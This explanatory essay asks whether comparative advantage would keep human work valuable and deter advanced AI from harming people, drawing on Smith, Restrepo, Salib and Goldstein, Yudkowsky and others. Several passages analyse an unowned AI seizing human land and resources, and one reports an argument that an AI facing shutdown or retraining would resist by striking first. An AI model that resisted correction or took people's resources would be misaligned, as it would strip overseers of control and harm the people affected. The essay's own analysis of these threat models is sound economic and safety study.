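# Comparative advantage and the value of trading with humans as AI improves

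## The claim that trade will protect humans

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two producers can both gain by specializing and trading, even if one of them is better at making everything. David Ricardo first stated it formally in 1817, according to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, and economists mostly use it to explain trade between countries. In recent years, some economists and legal scholars have applied it to artificial intelligence. They argue that even if AI systems could do every job better than any person, including manual jobs with the help of robots, people could still offer work worth paying for, and this would keep them fed and perhaps safe. Other writers, including the head of a leading AI company, doubt this.

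### Two claims in one

The strongest version of the argument applies even if AI is better than any human at every job, from medicine to hairdressing. AI still runs on chips, and the world has a limited number of them at any given moment. An hour of computing capacity ("compute") used to cut hair can't be used to design power grids. As AI improves, its best work becomes more valuable, so using compute for haircuts means giving up more. Humans need no compute to cut hair, so it makes sense to leave haircuts to them, however wide the gap in ability grows.

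From here defenders draw two conclusions, and they are different enough to need different evidence.

The wage claim assumes an economy in which humans own the AIs, courts work, and property is secure. It concerns whether people who have only their labor to sell can live on their wages. The economist Noah Smith discusses this kind of economy in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished in 2026 with a clarification at the top. Smith writes that he is assuming humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he lists the end of that arrangement among his worries.

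The claim that trade will protect humans concerns an AI that has its own aims and that nobody effectively owns. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that such an AI might prefer dealing with humans to pushing them aside. Its example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task this involves, including maintaining its own servers. But the AI can't use the same compute to steer a repair robot and to search for primes. It therefore does better to hire a human to look after the server racks, in exchange for something it can produce with little compute, such as the formula for a vaccine.

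Salib and Goldstein think trade would need legal support to keep the peace between humans and AIs. Under current law, an AI is the property of a company. The company has every reason to switch off or retrain a system with the wrong goals, and the system has every reason to resist, so each side does best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which would make a long series of small bargains possible and worth protecting. They also concede that trade in land or minerals would help only until those had been sold. After that, safety would depend on human labor being worth something to the AI.

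Neither the wage claim nor the restraint claim implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. A family's wages might cover the rent many times over, and an AI that nobody could stop might still take the land under their house because it found the land more useful than their work. Wages might also fall to almost nothing in a country whose citizens own the machines and live comfortably on dividends. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought close to this second case, in which people stay in the economy even if only as owners of capital and as consumers. A government can respond to a collapse in wages by taxing the owners of AI and supporting everyone else, but if the restraint claim fails, there may be no government able to tax anybody.

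### The economic terms, explained with a lawyer and her tax preparer

Salib and Goldstein explain comparative advantage with an example. Alice is a tax attorney who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and would charge her $300. Alice could do the return herself in half an hour.

Alice has the absolute advantage in tax returns, meaning she can prepare one with fewer resources than Betty. The resource here is time, and Alice needs thirty minutes while Betty needs sixty.

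Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the time or resources spent. Doing her own taxes takes half an hour she could have billed, so the return costs her $500. Hiring Betty instead saves her $200.

Comparative advantage means being able to make something while giving up less of other things than another producer would. Suppose that Betty's next-best use of the hour is keeping the books for a shop, at $200. To prepare a return, she then gives up $200 worth of other work, while Alice gives up $500 worth. Betty therefore has the comparative advantage, although she takes twice as long.

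The $300 between those two figures is the gain from trade, or how much more the pair have together by specializing than they would have had alone. The fee determines how they split it. With a fee of $300, Alice comes out $200 ahead and Betty $100. A fee of $210 would leave Betty almost nothing extra, and one of $490 would leave Alice almost nothing extra, but both should still accept either deal. The principle implies that there is a gain, but not how it will be divided.

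Smith writes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something, which is nearly true. But suppose that Betty could also practice law, and could bill $500 an hour. She would then be exactly half as productive as Alice at both jobs, a return would cost each of them $500 of legal work, and neither would gain by hiring the other. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* includes the missing condition, which is that there is room for trade as long as the robots are not better than us at everything in the same proportion. Exactly equal proportions would be a strange coincidence, but nearly equal ones would not, and they would leave only a small gain to share.

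An outside option is what a party gets if no deal is made. Betty's is doing the shop's books, and Alice's is doing her own taxes, so Betty will refuse anything under $200 and Alice will refuse to pay more than $500. The example also assumes that both women can walk away unharmed. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that in Ricardo's model the party who declines to trade falls back on supporting itself. A country with its own farms can tolerate that more easily than a person who owns nothing and needs wages to eat. The example also leaves Alice no option of seizing Betty's property instead of trading with her, but a powerful AI might be able to do something like that to humans.

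In a competitive market, every hour of the same work earns what the least valuable hour is worth to its buyer. Suppose Alice would pay up to $500 to have her tax return done, a dentist would pay $400, and the least eager client who still hires a preparer would pay $300. They all pay about $300, because if one preparer tried to charge Alice $450, another would drop the $300 client and do Alice's return for a little more than $300. If several new accountants move to town, they have to take clients who would pay only $220, and the fee drops to $220 for everybody. Betty then earns less for doing Alice's return, even though it is worth as much to Alice as before.

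So we can infer little about what human work would pay from its overall importance. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI (2026)* centers on the rule that, under perfect competition, wages equal marginal products, the extra output from a little more labor. In that model, when AI can do the same work as people, firms use whichever is cheaper, and during the transition the human wage for that work equals the price of having AI do it. Cheap AI therefore limits pay for that work. Defenders of the claim that trade will protect humans must reply that AI won't be cheap, because its time will have better uses.

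*Organizing Intelligence (2026)* asks what a firm would pay to add a human to a staff of far more competent AIs. The answer depends on the human. One worked case has ten workers who are good at the tasks themselves for every coordinator, a worker who is good at keeping a team productive. As AI competence rises, the task workers lose their jobs, while the coordinators move into AI teams and still earn more than their outside wage, though both groups' wages fall along the way. This is decent evidence that a human can be worth hiring beside a machine that beats people in every domain of work. It is weaker support for the strongest form of the claim, because the coordinators keep their jobs by being better than the AI at coordination.

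The last term is subsistence cost, the value of the food, energy, land and care needed to keep a person alive. Suppose Betty's fee for preparing tax returns falls to $5 an hour and the value of her bookkeeping falls to $4. She still has a comparative advantage in tax returns and gains a dollar an hour by preparing them, but she can't pay her rent. This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee her a living income. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that the theory shows which tasks humans should do to maximize joint output, but that something else has to ensure they do well out of it.

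### Who holds what

Smith's position is more careful than his title. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid work even when AI is better at every task, as long as something limits the supply of AI without limiting humans (compute is his main candidate). In the 2026 clarification, he stresses this condition and adds that the law should keep data centers from using up the land and energy people need. *What will remain for people to do* also argues that some tasks will be left for humans. It cites comparative advantage and two reasons that don't depend on productivity: people may prefer some things unautomated, and they may want a human to make certain moral judgments. Forethought reports that in the most straightforward models wages rise once machines can do everything humans can, but allows that wages might instead fall to zero.

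Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could give AIs a lasting reason not to attack humans, if the law lets AIs trade and human labor stays useful to them. Thompson (2025) reaches a related result without relying on comparative advantage. In his model, a greedy superintelligence doesn't take everything, either because people can flee to a rival AI, because a monopolist AI profits from their continued output, or because they can withhold future work from an AI that robs them. Thompson compares the monopolist to a rational autocrat, so this restraint is compatible with very heavy taxation.

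Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term but not in the long term. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that if AI is better at only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands until it employs almost everyone. This is an easy case for optimists, because humans are still better than AI at something. In the long run, he expected AI to become too broadly capable for the argument to hold. In a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, January 2026), he writes that the logic "starts to break down" if AIs are thousands of times more productive than humans. Even tiny transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner and of instructing, checking and enforcing a deal, could make trade with humans not worth the trouble. Wages might also be very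 low even if people technically had something to offer.

This conflicts with Smith's claim that no amount of AI superiority can overwhelm comparative advantage, though both views can be partly right. If deals cost nothing to make, trade still brings a gain however large the gap in ability between AI and humans. Once each deal has a cost, the gain has to exceed it, and somebody has to work out whether it does.

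Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objects to a different step in the argument. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes him as saying that Ricardo's law never implied that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because their labor wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. An older objection, in print by 2015, is that an AI able to eliminate humans could replace them with better trading partners. Both objections are about whether an AI would have to respect Betty's right to her office or her life, and both are compatible with the arithmetic of Alice and Betty.

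### The questions to put to the claim

The wage claim depends on the first five questions below, and the restraint claim depends on all seven. They are in this order because nobody can compare trade with theft before knowing what the trade is worth.

1. How much is there to gain when one side is better at everything, and which side gets it?
2. What limits the supply of AI labor, and does the same thing limit the supply of people?
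3. Can a person earn more than it costs to keep a person alive?
4. Horses lost their work to engines, and most of them were not kept on. Are humans in the same position?
5. How much of the gain is left after the cost of dealing with humans?
6. Would an AI with its own aims get more from trading with people, or from taking their land, energy and materials?
7. If trading is the better choice at first, how long does it stay that way as AI improves?

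## Working out the gains from trade when one side is better at everything

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. In England, a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make, and a certain amount of wine takes 120. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both. Ricardo concluded that Portugal should still buy its cloth from England. Portugal trades wine made by 80 men for cloth that would take 90 of its own men to make, which frees 10 men for other work. England trades cloth made by 100 men for wine that would take 120 men to make at home, so it saves the labor of 20.

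Portugal's lead over England is small, but an advanced AI's lead over people might be enormous. To see what happens as the lead grows, we need an example with numbers that are easy to change.

### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's law but doesn't believe that trade will protect humans from a superintelligence. He explains the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

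Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in all.

Now suppose Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs. It makes 60 buns in 16 hours and its other 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania stops baking and makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Both countries eat what they would have eaten without trade, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five.

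The saving comes from a difference in opportunity costs. Freedonia takes 36 minutes to make a hotdog, and could have baked 2.25 buns in that time. Sylvania takes an hour, but could have baked only 1.5 buns. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs.

Those two figures also limit the terms of trade, which are how much of one good a country exchanges for a unit of another. Sylvania won't sell a hotdog for fewer than 1.5 buns, because it could bake that many in the same time. Freedonia won't give more than 2.25. Yudkowsky's price of 2 buns lies between these limits, as do many others. At 1.5 buns, Freedonia trades 22.5 buns for the 15 hotdogs and saves three hours, while Sylvania saves nothing. At 2.25 buns, Freedonia saves nothing, and Sylvania gets its 30 buns for about 13 hotdogs, saving 6 hours and 40 minutes.

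### Making Freedonia a thousand times faster

Suppose Freedonia becomes *k* times faster at making both goods, while Sylvania stays as it is. Freedonia must still give up 2.25 buns to make a hotdog, because both goods have sped up equally. Both countries will therefore accept the same range of prices as before. If they keep swapping 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, Sylvania still works 45 hours instead of 50.

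Freedonia, by contrast, saves 1/*k* of an hour, because the 15 hotdogs it gets would have taken it 9/*k* hours to make and the 30 buns it gives in return take 8/*k* hours to bake. If it bargains Sylvania down to 1.5 buns per hotdog, it gives only 22.5 buns, which take 6/*k* hours, and saves 3/*k*. With *k* at 1,000, Freedonia saves 3.6 seconds at the original rate and 10.8 seconds at the lowest rate Sylvania would accept. Swapping 30 buns for 20 hotdogs at that lowest rate would raise the saving to 14.4 seconds, but Sylvania would then have no more baking to give up.

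Sylvania is no worse off than it would be alone. However fast Freedonia gets, Sylvania can still refuse to trade and feed itself in 50 hours. Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed*, argues for a similar result for human workers in an economy where AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they would produce what workers produced before AI existed. In Restrepo's model the economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise total output. The workers therefore can't produce more in the zone than the rest of the economy loses when they leave, which means the average wage with AI is at least as high as the average wage without it.

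This is a strong result, but it is about the average. A translator whose customers switch to AI might lose nearly all her income, and she can't move to the AI-free zone unless her customers come too. The argument also assumes that workers could produce as much in the zone as they used to. In Restrepo's model, output comes only from human work and compute, so the workers bring everything they need with them. Real workers would also need farmland and power stations, which AI companies might have bought.

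The bad news is that the stronger side's gain shrinks to seconds. If Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster, trade saves it 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. Measured in food, the gain is the same, because Freedonia can now bake 3.75 buns in 3.6 seconds, as many as it used to bake in an hour. But in the same 26 hours of work, it now makes 30,000 hotdogs and 30,000 buns on its own, and trade with Sylvania adds fewer than four buns to that.

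An AI in Freedonia's position that wants as many buns as possible should trade for a gain of four buns if its only alternative is to ignore Sylvania. But that gain is tiny relative to everything else the AI produces, so another option could easily outweigh it. If the AI could get five buns by using Sylvania's bakery for itself, it would prefer that to trading.

### When AI improves faster at some jobs than at others

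Defenders of trade with AI can object that AI's speed need not grow by the same factor at both tasks. AI might become a million times faster than people at searching for prime numbers but stay only twice as fast at replacing a failed drive in a server rack. An hour of a technician's work would then save the AI up to half an hour, which it could spend on primes. That would be a large gain, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on this kind of gap between AI's advantages at different tasks.

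When an AI hires a person to do a job, it can save at most the time it would have needed to do the job itself. If AI can do in 3.6 seconds a job that takes a person an hour, then hiring the person for that hour saves it at most 3.6 seconds, even if the person works for free. So an AI with robots that are a thousand times faster than human technicians has little to gain from hiring technicians, however good it is at finding primes.

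The table shows what happens when Freedonia improves at only one thing. In each row, I kept Sylvania's abilities the same and chose a price both countries would accept.

| Freedonia's hours for 10 hotdogs | Freedonia's hours for 15 buns | Cost of a hotdog to Freedonia | Price of a hotdog | Sylvania sells | Freedonia saves | Sylvania saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2.25 buns | 2 buns | hotdogs | 1 hour | 5 hours |
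| 6 | 2 | 4.5 buns | 3 buns | hotdogs | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 buns | no trade | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 buns | 1 bun | buns | 2 hours | 10 hours |

Both countries gain when Freedonia gets better at baking the buns it already supplies to Sylvania. But the gains from trade can disappear if Freedonia gets better at making hotdogs, which Sylvania trades for those buns. In the third row, Freedonia is exactly two and a half times as fast as Sylvania at both jobs. Making a hotdog takes as long as making 1.5 buns in either country, so neither gains from trade, as when Betty was half as productive as Alice at both jobs. Sylvania goes back to working 50 hours.

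The last row gives more reason for hope. Freedonia has become so good at making hotdogs that baking is now a poor use of its time, and Sylvania can earn a living from buns. Ricardo similarly expected that if England found a somewhat better way to make wine, its trade with Portugal might stop, but if the improvement were very large, the two countries might swap occupations. People who lose one job to AI might likewise have a comparative advantage in another. Switching would be harder for them than in the example, where Sylvania's hotdog makers can all bake.

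The economist Paul Samuelson used a similar example to correct colleagues who thought free trade must always raise American incomes. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) starts with an America whose index of real income per person is 0.5 without trade and 1.0 with it. If China becomes four times as productive at what it already exports, America gains because its imports get cheaper. If China instead becomes sixteen times as productive at what America exports, the two countries' cost ratios become equal and trade stops. American income then falls back to 0.5 and stays there unless the technology changes.

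Humans trading with AI would be in America's position, with a partner that keeps improving while they stay much the same. In Samuelson's arithmetic, they could lose everything they had gained from the trade, but they could not end up with less than they would have had without it. A person's income could still halve before reaching that limit.

In a footnote, Ricardo gives an example of nearly equal cost ratios. Two men can both make shoes and hats, but one is better by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes, so Ricardo has him make only shoes. To make a pair of shoes, this man gives up nine-tenths as many hats as his competitor would. Both men gain by specializing, but the gain they divide on each pair of shoes traded is only the remaining tenth.

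### Who gets the gain

Yudkowsky simply chose his price of 2 buns per hotdog. In a market, the price would depend on how many buyers and sellers there were and how much each could supply.

If Freedonia is a thousand times faster and wants 30,000 hotdogs, Sylvania could supply only 50 of them, even if it made nothing else all week. Freedonia therefore has to make hotdogs as well as buns. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's analysis allows for this. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that AI will make the bread and leave all the wine to humans, because a world with endless bread and hardly any wine would be a poor use of the AI's abilities.

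If many Freedonians compete to buy Sylvania's few hotdogs, they will bid the price up to 2.25 buns, the number they give up to make a hotdog themselves. Sylvania then gets the whole gain from trade. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, people whose work AI also does earn the value of the compute needed to replace them. Samuelson notes that a smaller China in his example would also earn more per person, and America would gain less from trading with it.

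But if a single AI does all the buying, and Sylvanians compete to sell to it, the price falls toward 1.5 buns. Sylvania is then hardly better off than it would be without trade, and the AI gets nearly all the gain.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants trade both to pay people well and to give AI a reason to leave them alone. On 15 hotdogs, the total gain is 11.25 buns, however fast Freedonia becomes. The more of those buns Sylvania gets, the less Freedonia would lose if the trade ended. If competition gives humans the best possible price, the AIs as a group lose nothing by ending the trade. A single AI that sets the price has the most to lose, but then humans gain almost nothing. A price in the middle gives both sides some reason to continue, but the AI's share still can't be more than the few seconds of work calculated above.

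### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo's result is arithmetic, and nobody in this debate seriously disputes it. The disagreement is over whether its assumptions would hold between humans and advanced AI. Four assumptions, each tested below, matter most: each side's labor continues to exist, each side owns itself and its resources, each side can live without the trade, and trading has no transaction costs.

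Yudkowsky stresses that the arithmetic assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Sylvania has hours of labor to sell in every version of the example, whatever price its hotdogs fetch. But if real workers' wages don't cover their food, there will be fewer workers to trade with the next year.

The second assumption is that Freedonia can't just take what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of an English dictator who has conquered Portugal. He would still do well to assign the Portuguese to whatever they have a comparative advantage in, but he would decide whether they benefited. Wentworth, in *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, makes the same point with the dictator of a small archipelago who wants as many buildings as possible. The dictator can use comparative advantage to decide which of his subjects should grow bananas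 to feed the builders, and his subjects don't have to agree.

Ricardo also assumed that resources mostly stay where they are. If capital and labor could move freely, he wrote, both the wine and the cloth should be made in Portugal, and England's capital and workers should move there. He thought investors' attachment to home and fear of foreign governments would prevent this. This assumption is harder to rely on with AI. A power station that supplies a town can be connected to a data center instead, and the townspeople can't join the more productive side, as English workers could have by moving to Portugal.

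The third assumption matters because a side that can't live without the trade will accept almost any terms. Wentworth gives the example of inland farmers who need salt to preserve their food. A government that controls the river can charge them so much that the trade is much like a threat. Humans as a whole are better placed than these farmers, since they could keep trading with one another if AI stopped trading with them. But that advantage depends on how many people and how much equipment they have left. According to Marginal Revolution University's *Comparative Advantage and the Tragedy of Tasmania*, when Tasmania was cut off from mainland Australia, the loss of trade and cooperation forced its people back to the most basic ways of living.

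The last assumption is that making a deal takes no time or effort. When Freedonia was only a little faster than Sylvania, trade saved it an hour, so it still gained if haggling took a few minutes. Once Freedonia is a thousand times faster, trading at the original exchange rate saves it 3.6 seconds, so if placing the order takes four seconds, it should make its own hotdogs.

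## Finding what limits the supply of AI labor

Freedonia had a fixed number of working hours, no matter how fast it became. If it could have cheaply added another baker whenever it wanted more buns, it would have had no reason to save time by trading with Sylvania. An AI's working hours depend on how many chips there are to run it, and companies can make more chips. The value of human work alongside AI therefore depends on how hard it is to add compute.

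### Smith's argument from scarce compute

Alice, the tax attorney, hires Betty because there is only one Alice and her hours are limited. In the Noahpinion post, Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. He thinks the constraint for AI is compute.

Suppose a one-hour appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor. The compute needed for the AI appointment could instead run an AI electrical engineer that does $2,000 worth of work. Using the compute for engineering while the human sees the patient produces $2,200 of value in total, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient. The human doctor therefore keeps her job, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

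One commenter asked Smith whether this argument would still hold if AI became as cheap and plentiful as microchips and solar panels. Smith replied that comparative advantage would matter however abundant AI became. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best. That raises the price of AI's time, so using it for its least valuable jobs remains wasteful. As AI produces more, he said, its opportunity cost rises without limit.

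Smith is right that as long as compute is finite, someone has to choose how to use it. But the doctor's pay depends on the size of the opportunity cost. That cost is $2,000 in his example only because the patient and the engineering client compete for the same compute.

### If companies can build more compute

Suppose companies can add enough compute for a one-hour appointment at a price *p* of $500. They will keep adding compute as long as somebody will pay more than $500 for that amount, so both the engineering client and the patient get what they need. The opportunity cost of the AI doctor's hour is now $500, even though the engineer's hour is still worth $2,000.

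How much the human doctor can charge depends on whether several of her appointments can replace one of the AI's. Some work can be replaced this way. For example, if an AI-driven robot lays bricks five times as fast as a bricklayer, five bricklayers can build the same wall in the same time. If five of the doctor's appointments can likewise replace one of the AI's, a patient who could pay $500 for the AI will pay up to $100 for each of hers, so she can charge at most 0.2*p*.

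For other work, a larger quantity can't make up for lower quality. Five visits to a doctor who can't recognize a rare cancer won't replace one visit to a doctor who can. The patient therefore compares one appointment with the AI to one with a human doctor. The AI appointment is worth $1,000 to him and costs *p*, so he gains $1,000 − *p*. The human appointment is worth $200, so he gains $200 minus her fee. He will choose her only if she charges no more than *p* − $800. If *p* is $500, she would have to pay him $300.

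In neither case can she charge more than $200, because that is all her appointment is worth.

| Price of compute for one AI appointment (*p*) | Highest human fee if five appointments replace one of the AI's | Highest human fee if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $500 | $100 | no fee is low enough |
| $50 | $10 | no fee is low enough |

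When compute is expensive, Smith's conclusion holds in both columns. When the price of compute is below $1,000, the human's fee falls with it. A doctor whose appointments no longer sell could look for work that people would still pay her to do, but her earnings there would also fall as compute got cheaper.

Smith's reply about abundance assumes that *p* rises with demand. It will if the supply of compute can't grow. But if companies can keep adding compute at the same cost, they will meet the extra demand and *p* will stay the same. Smith doubts they can. He cites Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that something other than energy limits compute. This is weak evidence, because a factory that costs twice as much might produce far more than twice as much computing capacity.

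AI workers are also easier to multiply than Alice, because a company that has trained an AI can run as many copies as its chips will hold. *Economic impact of AI*, a summary of the research group Epoch AI's work, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so the advanced agents alone could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week.

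### Newman's objection

In March 2024 the blogger Steve Newman, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. Newman asked why the overlord would feed and house inefficient human workers when it could put the same resources into "fabs fabs fabs" (chip factories). He accepted that compute is limited in the short term, but thought the opportunity cost of not building more factories would outweigh the opportunity cost that makes humans worth employing.

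Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. He repeated that comparative advantage needs a limit specific to AI. When Newman asked whether investment would remove that limit in the long run, Smith replied, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations." As a safeguard, he suggested limiting how much electricity data centers can use. Another idea was to nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does with some of its oil money.

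By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the argument. If nature or the law limits how many AIs the world can make and run, there should be plenty of work for people. Without either limit, governments could share out the wealth so that people wouldn't need jobs. If none of this happened, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace the full range of human skills. They still disagreed about the facts, as Newman didn't expect any serious natural limit.

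This agreement supports the wage claim more than the restraint claim. A government can enforce a limit on data centers against companies, but perhaps not against an AI that nobody can stop. But Newman's overlord owns all the food and land from the start. An AI that respected people's property would only have to decide whether a farmer's work was worth buying, not whether to feed her.

Newman also takes for granted that the overlord can pay for its factories. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when an economy could do this without drawing on human workers' savings. It treats AI workers as labor that investors can accumulate like machines. At first, human workers' savings from wages pay for some of the automation, so automation that cuts wages too early can undermine its own funding. Past a point called breakaway, the income from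 machines and AI workers is enough to pay for further automation. Adding AI workers then lowers total human pay if they are close substitutes for people, but raises it if they are poor substitutes.

### Restrepo's model of wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with two resources, human skill and a growing amount of compute. For each kind of work, α is the amount of compute that replaces an hour of human labor. If α for bookkeeping is 5, then 5 units of compute do as much bookkeeping as a person does in an hour. In this model, the total work done is always the sum of human and AI work, as it was for the bricklayers.

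Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, so α is finite for every job. The definition covers physical work, done with machines, and even therapy. An AI therapist might lack a human touch, but Restrepo argues that with enough compute it could make up for this by always being available and knowing the patient perfectly. A high α can represent the extra compute this would take.

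The model then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy can't keep growing without. If its quantity stays fixed while output grows, its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that food production, energy production and science may be examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics, is useful but not essential for growth.

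AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI did all the science and left farming to people, food would become so valuable that it would be worth moving some compute into farming. People could keep farming alongside it.

Each worker is then worth the compute she saves. Suppose a woman can translate, which would take 3 units of compute an hour to replace, or teach, which would take 8. She should teach, because that frees more compute for other uses. The higher of the two numbers, 8, is what Restrepo calls her compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If all work is bottleneck work, the output of the economy settles at

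*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the CEU of all workers added together),

where *Q* is the total amount of compute and *A* is the output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, the hourly wage of a worker with skill *s* is

*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

Suppose *A* is $1, and ten workers have a CEU of 5 each. With 100 units of compute, output is $150 an hour and each worker earns $5, so workers receive a third of all income. With 10,000 units, output is $10,050 and each worker still earns $5, but workers receive only 0.5% of income. As compute grows, labor's share tends to zero even though wages don't fall.

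The middle column of the doctor table follows from the same rule. One human appointment replaces a fifth of an AI appointment, so the human can charge a fifth of what the compute for an AI appointment costs.

Some supplementary work might stay entirely human, but it would pay less than *A* × CEU. If a potter earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace her, firms would use the compute. They leave pottery to people because there are already enough willing potters to keep the price low. This kind of work could be steady in Restrepo's model, but its wages can't keep rising forever.

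Restrepo's results are less optimistic than Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit. When a shortage of compute limits automation, *A* falls as compute grows, then levels off above zero, because once AI can do all the essential work, doubling compute roughly doubles output. Compute therefore keeps some value however abundant it becomes, and so does human labor. In a second version of the model, AI also does science and improves technology. Each unit of compute then produces more and more, and the equation for output implies that wages rise as well, although labor's share still vanishes.

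To show how small that share could get, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, while all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. The brain might be the wrong measure for wages, though, because a worker's pay depends on how much compute AI needs to do her job, which could be far less than her brain uses. For example, a pocket calculator needs very little compute to replace a person doing long division.

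### Whether average wages would fall

Restrepo's argument about the AI-free zone implies that average wages after AGI are at least as high as before. It assumes that markets are competitive and efficient, so workers earn what they add to output. It also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that an economy a hundredth of the size produces a hundredth as much. Otherwise, a small zone might produce less per worker than the old economy did.

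The result also depends on human skill and compute being the only scarce resources. Restrepo argues that if land is scarce too, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but workers who rent might not benefit because the gains could go to landowners.

Another assumption, which is easy to miss, is that the economy "before AGI" has no compute at all. This matters, for example, in an economy with two kinds of work, planning and building, where output is the square root of the product of the two amounts.

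In a simple example, one worker with no computers splits her hour evenly between planning and building, doing half a unit of each. Output is 0.5, and she earns all of it. If 100 units of compute become available that can plan but not build, and each unit does as much planning as she could in an hour, she spends the full hour building. Output rises to 10, and in a competitive market she earns half of it, or 5. If the computers can also build as well as she can, there are 101 units of human and machine effort in total, and output is highest when each task gets 50.5. Output rises to 50.5, but her hour is now worth only 0.5, the amount a unit of compute adds.

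Her wage has fallen by 90% while output has grown fivefold. Restrepo's result still holds, because her new wage of 0.5 equals what she earned with no computers. But real workers already use computers, so they are closer to the middle stage.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object to Restrepo's result on similar grounds. They say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question constant returns, since scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth, and people buy different things as they get richer. If the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power, workers might earn less than they add to output.

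Thompson and colleagues add that some work can't be separated from the person doing it. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, and no amount of compute can supply that. In slides on his model, Restrepo replies that even if everyone valued some human art form infinitely, it would support rising wages for only a few people.

Wages also fall sharply in a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, which Smith summarizes in the Noahpinion post. Human labor is very valuable in the model until machines take over the last task that only people could do. Wages then collapse, but not to zero, because comparative advantage still gives human work some value. Smith cautions that this is just one model, and he still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs.

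How suddenly automation would affect workers depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds a gradual transition. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move to their remaining tasks. An individual's wage can fall for a while, but total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but automation requires better algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. A profession's wage then drops suddenly when AI learns its last remaining task, because its members lose the extra pay they got for being the only people who could do it. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and algorithms to limit others.

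### Physical work

AI might need much more compute for physical work than for desk work. This is an old observation in robotics, known as Moravec's paradox. Machines find it hard to walk through a cluttered room, which people do easily, but they are good at arithmetic, which people find hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies the paradox to wages. In one example, output depends equally on desk work and physical work, and AI takes over the desk work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. Labor receives about half of all income between those two points, and its share goes to zero afterward.

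Restrepo lets α, the amount of compute needed to automate work, differ from job to job, although Bara describes Restrepo as assuming that it is the same for all work. Bara's real change is to let α be infinite for some essential physical work, so that no amount of compute could automate it. Labor then keeps a share of income permanently. The same happens if α is finite but the world's compute stops growing before there is enough to automate the physical work. If compute keeps growing, a very large but finite α only delays the loss of that share.

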